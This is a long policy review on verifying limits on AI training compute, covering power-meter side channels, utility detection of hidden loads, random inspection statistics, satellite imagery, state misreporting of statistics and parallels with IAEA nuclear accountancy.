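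Measurements from the real grid provide some evidence that a data centre's rhythm can be strong enough to detect from outside the building. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), a review of research on large computing loads, describes a year of measurements by Dominion, a Virginia utility. They showed a cycle of about 0.40 Hz, or one every 2.5 seconds, which was at first mistaken for a stability problem. This is slower than the cycles in the simulated training runs, but within the range that the detector searches.

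A rhythm near 0.4 Hz could also come from the equipment. Kimpson and colleagues found one between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz in the power management of a single A100. They expect such rhythms to matter less in a large cluster, because training synchronises the chips while their controllers stay out of step with one another. A verifier could also keep a list of known equipment rhythms for each site, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their detectors.

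In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the difference between training and inference more directly, on a single chip. They clamped a probe around the power cables of an NVIDIA H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. A classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, including for models that were not in its training data.

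That experiment supports the general idea but does not test the facility meter. The probe took 10 million readings a second and did not respond to changes slower than 34 Hz, so it could not have recorded a once-a-second rhythm or measured total energy. The experiment also used a single chip, which had no other chips to wait for, so the clearest sign of training was instead the brief drop in power when the chip updated the model's parameters. Using such probes for verification would require physical access to the hardware and probably continuous monitoring on site.

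Vercellino and colleagues have published power measurements of training, fine-tuning and inference on H100s, taken every tenth of a second, which is fast enough for the detector. But they measured individual servers and used a model to scale the results up to a facility. The detector still needs to be tested on a recording from an external meter at a large site where the researchers know what the chips were doing. Kimpson and his colleagues plan such a study but do not yet have the equipment.

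### Where to put the meter

Verifiers could measure power at the site's supply, at each rack, at each server or at each chip. A few standard meters may be enough for the whole site, but the verifier has to estimate and subtract cooling and other overheads, which introduces error. Meters on individual chips avoid most of this error. According to Baker and colleagues, chip-level meters may require redesigning the server to fit a device between each chip and its power supply, and covering every AI chip in the world's data centres would take millions of devices. One meter per rack is a compromise, with larger errors than one meter per chip.

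Equipment between the chips and the meter also changes the signal. According to the review of load models, a server's power supply keeps the facility's draw from changing on timescales shorter than roughly 50 milliseconds. That would blur much of the fine detail that Gargiulo and Kulp recorded at the chip, but would hardly affect a one-second cycle.

Energy storage can also remove the cycle. The power supply proposed in *EasyRider* protects the grid by spreading millisecond changes in the chips' power draw over 30 seconds or more. Operators may install such equipment for this reason alone, and a meter at the site's entrance would then no longer record the training cycle. Kimpson and colleagues recommend placing a meter between the storage and the chips, or on the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the storage is inside the rack, the meter has to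 be there too.

A meter at the entrance would still record nearly the same total energy. A verifier may therefore want one set of meters that covers every supply to the site and another close enough to the chips to detect the rhythm.

### How to secure it

The verifier must be confident that the operator cannot alter the readings, and the operator must be confident that the meter is not a spying device. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on one simple, published design and use it everywhere. The operator could scan the devices before installation and take apart a random sample. The verifier could buy the parts from suppliers it trusts and seal each meter in a case that would show any tampering.

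A sealed meter is of little use if some of the power bypasses it. Inspectors would have to look for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators, ideally during construction, while the wiring is still visible. They could also check whether the cooling system and the heat leaving the building match the recorded power, and they could use cameras to monitor the meters and the chips between visits.

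The readings are commercially sensitive, even more so than hourly billing data. Baker and colleagues would follow the practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors read instruments on site while the facility's owner watches. A trusted computer next to the meter could also analyse the readings and release only an agreed amount of information. Sending the verifier the full record over the internet would be more convenient but riskier for the operator.

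### Which other checks it needs

The most important check to add to a meter is whether the declared work took place, because the energy calculation is valid only if it did. The verifier could repeat randomly chosen parts of a declared training run on computers that it controls and compare the results. This would also show which number format the developer used and roughly how much energy the work takes. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to fake results that pass a simple re-run, so the verifier would need further tests of the code and data.

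Network taps, which copy data passing between chips, could provide evidence that does not depend on energy measurements. But taps between servers would miss much of the traffic, and capturing all of it would require changes to the hardware that connects the chips. The verifier could read the data only if it were unencrypted or the operator supplied the key.

The verifier also needs a reliable count of the chips, because β is a share of their capacity. Inspectors could track random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. This would help to show that the operator had not moved chips to another building. A meter at the declared site could not detect chips running elsewhere, so finding them would require a separate search.

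Employees could report what the equipment misses. An engineer might know that a declared inference cluster was really training a model, and a technician might know about a cable that bypasses the meter. Baker and colleagues propose regular private meetings between the verifier and the operator's staff, so that the operator can't tell who has reported something. They consider whistleblower programmes and interviews much closer to being ready than the technical checks. The value of these programmes and interviews depends on how many people know about a violation, and that number may fall as AI takes over more of the engineering.

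## Can grid records reveal a data centre that nobody declared?

An undeclared data centre that uses the public grid leaves evidence in the utility's records, either as billed electricity or as unexplained losses. Utilities have experience with both, because they search for stolen power and for customers who mine cryptocurrency without permission. Their records can reveal quite small sites if the utility is honest and the site either has its own meter or has none. A site that shares a much larger customer's meter is harder to find, and finding it would probably require physical inspections.

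### Balancing one line

A feeder is a power line that carries electricity from a substation to the customers of a neighbourhood. The United States has about 200,000 of them, and Parshall gives their typical load as about 6 MW. To find stolen power, a utility compares the electricity entering a feeder with the total on the customers' meters. An invented example for one hour:

| Reading | kWh |
|---|---|
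| Electricity entering the feeder | 4,000 |
| Sum of the customers' meters | 3,830 |
| Expected losses in wires and transformers | 140 |
| **Unexplained remainder** | **30** |

If the loss estimate is right, something on this line is drawing 30 kW without a meter.

This method applies the national energy balance to a few streets, and it is more precise mainly because the total is smaller. The hidden load makes up 18 per cent of the gap between supply and metered use on this feeder, but it would be about a millionth of the electricity lost or unaccounted for in the US national balance. The method is also more precise because smart meters record use every hour or quarter of an hour. The utility can therefore compare supply and metered use for the same hour, whereas national sales figures mix different billing periods.

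The loss estimate is the weak point, because if the wires really lost 170 kWh, nothing is missing. A utility can avoid much of this problem by looking for a sudden change in the remainder instead of a high level. A remainder that jumps by 26 kW and stays there suggests a new load, even if the loss estimate was wrong all along. Small meter errors hardly matter either, since a meter that reads 1 per cent too low still records a 26 kW jump as 25.7 kW.

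Parshall tried this on the network of the Caltech campus in California. The remainder normally fluctuated by about 4 to 5 kW, so a jump of 26 kW stood out. But about once a day it jumped by 19 to 24 kW for ordinary reasons, so a single jump is weak evidence. The method also missed any load that was already running when monitoring began. Nobody has repeated the test on a utility's feeder, which can have more than a thousand customer meters with slightly different clocks.

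A line balance detects only unbilled electricity, so, like the national balance, it cannot reveal a data centre that pays for its power. To find one that does, the utility has to examine that customer's own meter readings.

### Stolen power in British Columbia

In 2006 BC Hydro, British Columbia's public utility, estimated that cannabis growers were stealing 500 GWh a year. *Letter from Greg Reimer* (Reimer, 2016), by a BC Hydro executive, gives a later estimate of 850 GWh, worth about 105 million Canadian dollars. Parshall calculates that 850 GWh would have supplied roughly 3,000 to 4,800 sites with 20 to 32 kW of lighting each, about the load of a small AI cluster. The stolen electricity was about a seventh of what BC Hydro recorded as line losses and its own use, so the theft was hard to distinguish from ordinary losses.

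A provincial regulation required BC Hydro to estimate how much electricity unknown, unmetered loads were using and where they were. The utility first planned 30,000 measurement points, but then decided that 9,000 would be enough to balance every feeder and that equipment already on the grid or on order was accurate enough (BC Hydro, 2015). That is about six points per feeder, and each feeder serves about 1,300 customers. The balance could therefore only narrow the search to a section of line, and field staff had to confirm the theft on site.

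Theft fell by a total of 1,139 GWh from 2012 to 2015, according to Reimer. An undated fact sheet, BC Hydro's *Smart Metering program*, puts the reduction at more than 80 per cent. The new smart meters on customers' premises and the analysis of their readings probably account for most of the reduction. Theft had been declining since 2012, but BC Hydro began connecting the grid devices only in October 2014 and introduced balancing across feeders in its 2016 fiscal year (BC Hydro, 2016).

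The starting figure is also disputed. The Invermere Valley Echo, a local newspaper, reports that the opposition politician Adrian Dix accused the government of inflating the theft estimate to justify the meters. Reimer replied that the 2006 estimate rested on three independent methods and that a university study had confirmed the scale of the theft. If Dix was right, the reduction is overstated too. But The Tyee (2018) reported that police requests for customers' bills fell by 90 per cent after 2014, to between 300 and 500 a year. The police gave no official reason, though one officer thought smart meters had made it harder to steal power.

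### Unregistered cryptocurrency mines

Cryptocurrency mines resemble AI clusters more closely than cannabis farms do, because they consist of specialised chips that run day and night. Parshall lists cases from several countries:

- **Washington state.** By March 2018 the utility in Chelan County had identified 28 unauthorised mines and shut down 19. Its staff watched for large, lasting rises in consumption, among other signs.
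- **Malaysia.** The national utility uncovered 14,489 premises between 2020 and 2025 and put its losses at 5.14 billion ringgit. It tracks jumps in demand and checks meters for tampering.
- **Irkutsk, Russia.** In August 2025 the regional electricity retailer estimated that there were more than 8,000 suspected illegal mines. According to a deputy energy minister, a resident who uses more than 30 to 40 per cent of an apartment building's electricity arouses suspicion.
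- **Dagestan, Russia.** Engineers cut off the internet in two villages without warning. The load on the grid fell by 3.2 MW, which they attributed to about 900 mining machines.

These figures include only the mines that utilities found or suspected, so they don't show how many were missed. China's experience suggests that mines can escape detection. In 2021 its government cracked down on mining and ordered officials to analyse abnormal electricity use. Researchers at Cambridge estimated that China's share of the world's Bitcoin computing was almost zero that August and 22 per cent in September, which they took as a sign of underground mining.

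Utilities also find many hidden loads without analysing data. In 2013, only 8 per cent of the theft leads of five British energy suppliers came from data analysis, while 26 per cent came from meter readers and 24 per cent from tip-offs, the police and other sources. Smart meters were rare in Britain then, so data analysis may supply a larger share now.

In nearly all these cases the operator was stealing power or running a business on a household tariff, so the utility was losing money and had a reason to search. A utility has no such reason to investigate a data centre that pays the commercial rate. A regulator would have to ask for the search, and might need a new law to do so.

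### The dispute over Sacramento's records

Searching for unusual customers means going through the records of people nobody suspects. This led to a lawsuit in California, where the Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD) searched the records of its 650,000 customers for more than a decade to help police find cannabis growers. SMUD passed on more than 33,000 tips, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that represented the plaintiffs. Parshall cites a press report, based on court filings, that the threshold for a tip fell from 7,000 to 2,800 kWh a month between 2014 and 2023. The lower threshold equals an average draw of 3.8 kW.

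High consumption often has an innocent explanation. One plaintiff, Alfonso Nguyen, says in a statement published by EFF that sheriff's deputies came to his home twice. On the second visit they told him that SMUD had reported his electricity use, and they accused him of growing marijuana, which he says he has never done.

SMUD's *Opposition to Petitioners' Verified Writ of Mandate* (2025) argued that customers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the quantity of electricity they use. The court ruled against SMUD in November 2025, but on narrow grounds. Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) found that SMUD had broken a state law on the confidentiality of customer data. It ordered SMUD to stop giving police customer information for whole zip codes unless there is an "ongoing investigation", which does not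 include routine requests made in the hope of finding a crime. The court rejected the claim that the programme violated the state constitution, as well as all claims against the city. According to EFF's *Motion for Attorney's Fees and Costs* (2026), the court did not accept SMUD's defence that it owned the data.

The order binds one utility and concerns requests from law enforcement, but an AI regulator would be making a similar request if it asked a Californian utility for every heavy user in a district without suspecting anyone in particular. Having the utility search its own records and pass on only the suspicious addresses would not avoid the problem, because SMUD did that. Legislators would have to authorise the search explicitly.

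A search of electricity records would be less intrusive if it left out homes. Even a small AI cluster uses about seven times Sacramento's lower threshold, so household records would add little. Parshall notes that American law gives commercial customers less protection from searches than residential ones, and that inspectors can sometimes obtain administrative warrants for business premises. Feeder readings should raise fewer privacy concerns than individual meter readings, because each feeder reading combines the use of many customers.

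### Small sites on their own meters

Parshall examines whether American grid data could reveal AI training spread over many small sites. Developers normally train a model in one place because the chips have to exchange results constantly. With newer methods, groups of chips can work separately for a while and exchange updates occasionally, so developers no longer need one big building for a large run.

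The smallest site in the study has 16 H100 chips, the threshold below which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would let owners leave a cluster unregistered. With cooling, it draws about 26 kW, as much as 20 average American homes, so Parshall thinks it is very unlikely to be on a residential meter. He assumes that the meter readings are not falsified, that hidden sites use grid power, and that another system checks the declared data centres.

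Parshall looks for two signs: a high average load and constant use. The first narrows the search only moderately, because about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kW. Constant use is much rarer. A typical business closes at night and averages about half its peak load, whereas a cluster training around the clock stays close to its peak. Of 796 measured buildings averaging at least 50 kW, only six had an average load above 90 per cent of their peak in a typical month. He concludes that utilities could almost always identify a cluster that has its own meter. About 85 per cent of American commercial meters are smart meters, which can collect the necessary data.

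Some ordinary buildings would also look like training sites. If the same share applied to the roughly 490,000 American buildings of that size, there would be about 3,700 of these. Inspectors could visit that many, but the true number is uncertain because the measured buildings are mostly universities and public buildings, and Parshall did not pick them at random. About 116,000 commercial buildings also contain a data-centre room, and some of these may use power as steadily as a small AI cluster.

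### Random inspections behind larger meters

If a cluster draws its power through a larger customer's meter, that customer's own consumption can hide both signs. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough electricity to hide a 16-chip cluster, and he proposes inspecting a random sample of them. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 130 such clusters working for two years, and inspectors could expose it by finding just one.

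The number of inspections follows from the chance that every cluster escapes:

1. If inspectors visit *k* of the 235,000 sites, any one cluster escapes with probability 1 − *k*/235,000.
2. All 130 escape with a probability of about (1 − *k*/235,000)¹³⁰.
3. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, this must equal 0.05. The probability for a single cluster is then 0.05 to the power of 1/130, or 0.977.
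4. The inspectors therefore have to visit 2.3 per cent of the sites, which is about 5,350 in two years or 2,700 a year.

On average, they would find three of the 130 clusters. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

Larger runs are easier to catch because they need more sites. The table gives Parshall's figures, rounded, for 16-chip clusters, again for a 95 per cent chance of detection within two years. The last column is for inspectors who do not know the size of the hidden clusters and so must search for several sizes at once.

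| Training run (operations) | Hidden clusters | Inspections a year | If half the visits to a hidden cluster miss it | If the cluster size is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,100 | 48,200 | 40,000 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,650 | 5,300 | 6,700 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 270 | 530 | 800 |

Random inspections therefore look practical for enforcing the American states' threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but they would be a huge undertaking for the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, at least in a country as large as the United States.

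Whether 95 per cent is high enough depends on what the operator stands to gain. Parshall uses a simple model in which an operator breaks the rules if the chance of being caught is below gain ÷ (gain + penalty). In this model, a 95 per cent chance deters anyone whose gain is less than 19 times the penalty. If a developer or a state expected an enormous advantage from a secret model, deterring them would require a higher chance of detection or a heavier penalty.

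### How far the estimate holds

The main estimate assumes that every visit to a hidden cluster succeeds, but inspectors may fail to recognise the equipment or miss the room it is in. If half of these visits fail, finding a run spread over many sites takes twice as many inspections. The increase is larger for a run at one or two sites, because inspectors may have to go through the whole list more than once. Repeat visits may also help less than the formula implies, since an inspector is likely to miss a cluster that an earlier one overlooked.

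Parshall also assumes that meter data would reveal every cluster attached to a customer too small to mask it. To test this, he added the load of an imaginary cluster to real readings from 804 meters and applied a very simple rule that flagged any lasting rise of at least 20 per cent in monthly energy. With the results weighted to match American customers, the rule missed 17 to 26 per cent of the clusters. Adding the missed sites back to the list roughly doubles the number of inspections. If half of all visits also fail, the number of inspections needed for 10²⁶ operations rises from 2,650 to more than 10,000 a year, still well below OSHA's total.

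Better analysis of the meter data might reduce these numbers, but it can also produce too many false alarms. Parshall tried to detect the rhythm of training from points further up the grid. He aimed for one false alarm a day on each line. At that rate, 200,000 feeders would produce about six million a month.

The hardware assumptions could also become outdated. Newer chips can provide the same computing capacity for about 15 to 18 kW instead of 26, so a cluster would stand out less. But nobody knows how much extra computation distributed training needs at the scale of a frontier model. If it needs much more than Parshall's simulations suggest, the developer would have to use more sites, and inspectors would find one sooner. People might also reveal the network before an inspector arrives. Parshall expects each cluster to need about one hands-on repair a year, and electricians, internet providers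 and building staff might notice unusual equipment.

Another weakness of the study is that AI wrote the appendices and most of the footnotes, according to Parshall. The appendices contain the inspection formula, which anyone can check by hand. They also contain the meter tests and most details of the utility cases, which take much more work to verify.

The study does not cover off-grid power. Investigators cannot find a site with no grid connection from a line balance or a search of customers' meters, so they would need fuel records, permits or thermal images.

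### Foreign grids and satellite images

Parshall limits his conclusion to a country whose own authorities trust the readings. An inspector there can get feeder data and meter records from the utilities and has a legal way to enter the buildings. A foreign verifier needs the other government's consent for all of this. If that government is running the hidden site, it can withhold or alter the records. It could also refuse random foreign inspections of its factories, hospitals and offices.

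Wasil and colleagues suggest spying on a rival's grid. This might help confirm a suspicion about one large site, but it would not replace the method in Parshall's study, which needs readings from across the country and a list of customers to inspect.

Satellites do not depend on the other state's records. Wasil and colleagues note that commercial satellites can show details smaller than a metre, including specialised cooling units and the movement of computing equipment. Infrared images can show the heat from a large computing site even when the building is hard to recognise. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to check what states report about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections. An AI agreement could forbid states to interfere with this kind of observation, as nuclear arms treaties have done.

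Parshall, citing other researchers, says satellites can readily detect data centres larger than about 10 MW. His hypothetical 32 MW training site would need at least 5,000 square metres for the chips and their cooling, so it should be visible. But a 10 MW site with H100s could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ 8-bit operations in a year at 40 per cent utilisation. Satellites are therefore more useful for finding a secret frontier run in one place than for enforcing a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and they offer little help against a network of 26 kW sites. Satellite images also don't show what the chips are computing. If a large data centre is not on the list of declared sites, the verifier can ask the government for an explanation or an inspection.

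## What changes when the reporting party has a reason to mislead?

Statistical offices look for honest mistakes, such as a missing return or a meter read on the wrong day. They expect whoever supplied a wrong figure to correct it when asked. In assessing checks for an AI agreement, Wasil and colleagues instead assume that one party is trying to hide a data centre or a training run. If a statistician asks such a party about an odd figure, the party may reply with a more plausible false figure.

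A regulator checking a domestic company can usually rely on the utility's figures even if the developer lies. In an agreement between states, the government under suspicion compiles the national figures and may also own the utilities. IEA staff can question a figure, but they have no right to read the meters themselves. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that self-reporting by developers does not replace outside verification, and the same reasoning applies to a state reporting on itself.

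An agreement could also make the electricity figures less reliable. In 2007 Li Keqiang, a provincial party secretary who later became China's premier, told the American ambassador that he judged his province's economy by electricity production, rail freight and bank loans, because the official statistics were "man-made". Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin recount this in *Is Chinese Growth Overstated?* (2017), on the New York Federal Reserve's blog Liberty Street Economics. Electricity was a useful check on growth partly because superiors judged local officials by growth rather than electricity production. If electricity figures were used to check states under an AI agreement, states would have a new reason to alter them.

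### China's missing coal

In 2015 China's National Bureau of Statistics (NBS) raised its figures for past coal use. Korsbakken, Peters and Andrew, in *Uncertainties around reductions in China's coal use and CO2 emissions*, report that the revision raised the figure for energy from coal by 13.6 per cent for 2013, and by 12 to 14 per cent for every year from 2005. The figures for oil and gas changed much less. The coal missing from the old 2013 figure would have generated about 1,100 TWh in power plants that are 40 per cent efficient, which is more than a quarter of annual US electricity sales.

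Outside analysts had doubted the old figures for years. *Verification of energy consumption in China*, by Akimoto, Ohara and colleagues, used satellite measurements of nitrogen dioxide, a gas that burning fuel produces. Nitrogen dioxide over the North China Plain increased by about 50 per cent between 1996 and 2002. Emissions calculated from provincial energy statistics rose by only 25 per cent, those calculated from the IEA's by 15 per cent, and those from China's national totals by even less. *Multiannual changes of CO2 emissions in China*, by Berezin, Konovalov and colleagues (2013), later used similar data to estimate that China's carbon dioxide emissions grew by 3.7 to 8.3 per cent a year from 1996 to 2001. Global inventories, which rely on energy statistics, had shown no growth.

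The official figures also contradicted each other. In *The gigatonne gap in China's carbon dioxide inventories*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2012) added up the provinces' raw coal use for 2010 and got 3,910 million tonnes, 24 per cent more than the national figure of 3,163 million. The NBS attributed such gaps to the different factors that provinces used to convert fuels into standard units. Guan and colleagues pointed out that this could not explain a gap in raw tonnes, which need no conversion.

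A third warning came from the statistical difference in China's coal balance. David Fridley of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory told the environmental group NRDC that the difference had grown from 55 million tonnes in 2009 to 274 million in 2012. Apart from China, only the United States and India used more than 274 million tonnes of coal in total, according to Korsbakken and colleagues.

China corrected the figures itself, using an economic census for 2013 that collected data from, in principle, every business in industry and services. In other years, the authorities survey large firms and only a sample of small ones. After the revision, the statistical difference for 2013 was 0.1 per cent. The IEA's *Special data release with revisions for the People's Republic of China* explains that most of the unallocated coal was assigned to industry's consumption. The outside analysts had been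 right that the figures were too low, but they could not determine how much coal had been burned or who had burned it.

They also could not separate error from manipulation. Guan and colleagues describe small mines and coal-washing plants with no records and no staff qualified to report. They also describe political pressure in both directions: local officials overstated energy use to match inflated output figures, while national efficiency targets encouraged understatement. Unearthed, a news site run by the campaign group Greenpeace, reports in *How China produced more coal than it thought in 2013* (2015) that provinces altered figures to meet energy targets and that mines ordered to close kept working in secret. The NBS gave no specific explanation, according to the EIA's *Recent statistical revisions suggest higher historical coal consumption in China* (2015).

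The revision shows that a very large discrepancy can remain in official tables for a decade while outsiders argue about its cause. It does not mean that China's electricity figures are 14 per cent too low, because electricity is easier to count than coal from thousands of small mines.

### Two records of the same shipment

When goods cross a border, the exporting and importing countries each record them, and neither controls the other's records. Fisman and Wei (2003), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, compared Hong Kong's recorded exports to China with China's recorded imports from Hong Kong, product by product. The gap was larger for products with higher Chinese taxes, with each additional percentage point of tax associated with 3 per cent more evasion. Honest recording errors would not rise with the tax rate, so the pattern is good evidence of deliberate evasion, though it does not prove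 evasion in any single shipment.

Clark and Wong (2021), in *Did the U.S. Bilateral Goods Deficit With China Increase or Decrease*, applied the idea to the trade conflict that began in 2018. The United States had always recorded more imports from China than China recorded as exports to the United States. After the new American tariffs, this gap shrank and then reversed, a shift of $88 billion by the end of 2020. Clark and Wong compared products affected by the tariffs, or by changes in Chinese export taxes, with products affected by neither. They attribute the shift as follows:

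- **$55 billion** to American importers who understated their purchases to avoid tariffs
- **$12 billion** to Chinese exporters who had new tax reasons to report more
- **$20 billion** to other causes

Most of the false reporting they identified was therefore in the American figures, and companies did it, not governments. Liberty Street Economics' *U.S. Imports from China Have Fallen by Less Than U.S. Data Indicate* (2025) reports that the shift had grown to $158 billion by 2024. But Clark, who wrote that update, thinks at least $50 billion of the shift may come from small parcels that entered the country legally and that American import statistics leave out.

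Comparing two countries' records of the same trade (mirror data) is better at eliminating explanations than at identifying the right one. *China's Customs-BOP Gap Is Not a Customs Problem*, by Peters and a co-author, says of such data that "it tells you what you can rule out". In 2024, one official measure of China's goods surplus was $184 billion smaller than another. The paper concludes that customs fraud was not the main cause, because partner countries' records broadly matched China's customs figures.

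Comparing a false record with a third figure sometimes reveals that it is false. The EIA's *China imported record amounts of crude oil in 2023* (2024) notes that China's customs office recorded more crude oil from Malaysia in 2023 than Malaysia produced. Industry analysts believe that much of it was Iranian oil that traders had relabelled to avoid American sanctions. Exposure does not seem to have stopped the practice. Baird Maritime, a shipping news site, reported that China recorded 2.19 million tonnes of crude from Indonesia and none from Iran in December 2025. In the whole of 2024, it had recorded about 0.1 million tonnes from Indonesia. Reuters had reported that the surge pointed to disguised Iranian oil.

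When a country sells electricity to a neighbour, the neighbour also records the sale, but no other country records the electricity a data centre uses at home. Imported AI chips do leave a second record, in the country that exports them. Wasil and colleagues suggest checking customs records for far more chip imports than a country's declared sites need. They add that a state could avoid this check by making its own chips or using older ones. It could presumably also route imports through other countries, as the oil traders did.

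### Night-time light and economic growth

Cities become brighter at night as their economies grow, and a government cannot easily fake the light that satellites record. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates*, used night-time light to test reported growth. His data covered 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to a Becker Friedman Institute summary. The same increase in light came with higher reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. He estimates that autocracies overstate growth by about 35 per cent, so a true rate of 2 per cent is reported as 2.7 per cent.

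Martinez found a larger overstatement where governments had a stronger incentive to exaggerate or faced weaker constraints on doing so. This suggests manipulation, because honest mistakes by weak statistical offices in poor countries should not depend on how much a government gains from a favorable figure.

Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin reached a more favourable conclusion about China. They used night-time light to decide how much weight to give to electricity production, rail freight and bank loans as signs of growth. They found it very unlikely that China's growth rate at the end of 2015 was much below 6 per cent. The official rate was 6.8 per cent, and some financial analysts had claimed that the true rate was below 3 per cent. However, they set their estimate to match the official figures before 2012, so it could not reveal any exaggeration already present in those figures. Martinez's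 result is an average over many governments and does not show whether any particular one exaggerated, so both findings may be correct.

The satellite data also has faults. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a review by researchers at the University of Waikato and the World Bank, explains that the older satellites that many economists still use blur their images and record bright city centres as no brighter than the suburbs. This harms studies of small areas more than comparisons of whole countries. Even accurate light data would reveal little about computing, because a data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat inside a closed building.

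### How inspectors account for plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has decades of experience in checking states that may have a reason to lie. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material and accept inspections. As with electricity, the state and its companies keep the books, but the IAEA then tests them in four steps:

1. **Declared inventory.** The operator records all the material that enters and leaves each part of a plant, and the state reports the changes to the IAEA.
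2. **Physical inventory.** At intervals, typically once a year, the operator measures everything that is there.
3. **Remainder.** The amount that should be there according to the books, minus the amount measured, is the "material unaccounted for".
4. **Inspection.** Inspectors select items at random, weigh them, measure their radiation with the IAEA's own instruments and send samples to its laboratories. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits.

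The books of an invented plant that makes plutonium fuel might look like this:

| Line | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Inventory at the start of the year | 400 |
| Received during the year | +1,000 |
| Shipped during the year | −950 |
| **Expected inventory** | **450** |
| Measured inventory | 446 |
| **Material unaccounted for** | **4** |

Scales and laboratory tests are never exact. If the standard error of the whole balance is 0.5 per cent of the plutonium received, or 5 kg, measurement error could easily explain a remainder of 4 kg. The IAEA compares the uncertainty with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state could make one bomb, which is 8 kg for plutonium. For inspectors to have a 95 per cent chance of noticing a loss while raising a false alarm only 5 per cent of the time, the loss must be about 3.3 standard errors. Here that is 16.5 kg, or about two significant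 quantities.

At larger plants the yearly balance is far too coarse. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its balance has a standard error of 1 per cent, 264 kg (33 significant quantities) could go missing before the balance showed a loss with the same level of confidence. The IAEA therefore adds more frequent measurements, seals and continuous surveillance at such plants.

The remainder alone would not reveal careful misreporting. An operator who steals 20 kg of material can overstate what is left by 20 kg, and the books will still balance. The IAEA guards against this by taking its own measurements, to check that a container declared to hold 2 kg of plutonium does hold 2 kg. National energy balances don't include a comparable check by inspectors.

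### What inspectors can measure again

Plutonium still exists after a dispute begins, so inspectors may be able to measure it later. In 1994, a fuel plant at Tokai in Japan had about 70 kg of plutonium stuck inside its equipment, where inspectors could not measure it accurately. The operator took the equipment apart and cleaned it, and within about two years the amount was below 10 kg. Plutonium can also carry traces of how it was processed. North Korea declared in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion, but the IAEA's samples indicated that it had done so several times.

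Electricity use cannot be measured afterwards, because it leaves no stock to recount. If a verifier's meter at a 1 GW data centre fails for two weeks, the site may have used 336 GWh in that time. At 40 per cent utilisation on H100 chips, this is enough for about 4 × 10²⁶ operations in 16-bit arithmetic, four times the threshold in California. The verifier can then only look for other records, such as the utility's bill, and in the worst case the suspected state also produced those.

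| Feature | Nuclear accountancy | National electricity statistics | Compute check with the verifier's meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the books | Operator and state | Utilities and state | Developer or state |
| Who tests them | IAEA inspectors | The state's own statisticians | The verifier |
| Unit of account | Part of one plant | Whole country | One data centre |
| Remainder | Material unaccounted for | Statistical difference | Energy that the declared work does not explain |
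| Uncertainty | Often 0.2–1% of the material handled | Up to about 1% of supply is acceptable | 6–116% of the chip's capacity in single-chip tests |
| Quantity that matters | 8 kg of plutonium | None defined | A legal threshold, such as 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Later recount | Yes | No | Only of the chips, or by repeating declared work |

Similar percentages in nuclear accountancy and electricity statistics apply to very different totals. One per cent of a plant's plutonium may be enough for a few bombs, while 1 per cent of a large country's electricity would supply many frontier training runs.

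Chips are the closest equivalent to plutonium in a compute check because they persist and inspectors can count them again later. But while missing plutonium is a violation in itself, a chip that is accounted for may still have been used for undeclared work all year. A chip count therefore gives an upper limit on computation but does not show how much took place.

Accountancy also covers only what a state has declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme, much of it at undeclared sites, while the IAEA was regularly checking the country's declared material. States then negotiated an additional protocol that gives the IAEA more information and wider access. Under an AI agreement, even excellent meters at every declared data centre would not cover undeclared ones.

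Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules about data-centre computations today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Their proposal includes special verification hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have inspected and trust. This data centre would do some of the work that the IAEA's laboratories do for plutonium.

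### How large must a lie be?

Defenders of statistics can reply that a government cannot change one number alone. Recorded generation has to match the fuel that power plants burned, which has to match the output of mines and the exports that other countries recorded. Burning the fuel also produces gases that satellites detect. A government that removes a data centre from one table may have to alter several others, which involves more officials, any of whom might reveal the change.

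Martinez's research gives this reply some support. In the interview *Luis Martinez exposes way dictators exaggerate economic performance* (University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy, 2022), he says that autocratic governments avoid inflating figures that outsiders can check, such as trade, and instead inflate public investment and government consumption. Cross-checks therefore discourage lies, but they also push governments to falsify figures that nobody else records.

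A state can hide a data centre in its breakdown of domestic electricity use without making its national totals inconsistent. For example, it can report its fuel, generation and total consumption truthfully but record the data centre as an aluminium smelter. Wasil and colleagues mention another method, putting the data centre inside a power plant, where its consumption could be counted as the plant's own use.

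Past successes may also make cross-checking look more effective than it would be against a state. American importers, Chinese mine owners and local officials each misreported for their own reasons, and nobody made their figures agree. A central government with authority over the utilities, the customs office and the statisticians could make their figures agree. The known cases also leave out any misreporting that analysts missed.

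Consistency checks help most against a state that lies carelessly. Such a state might leave coal-fired data centres out of its electricity figures but forget to remove the coal burned for them from its coal figures. Power plants burn about 3.8 million tonnes of typical Chinese raw coal to supply a 1 GW site for a year. The gap in China's coal balance was enough to supply about 15 such sites in 2009 and more than 70 in 2012. Analysts noticed the 2012 gap, but could not say where the coal had gone until the census.

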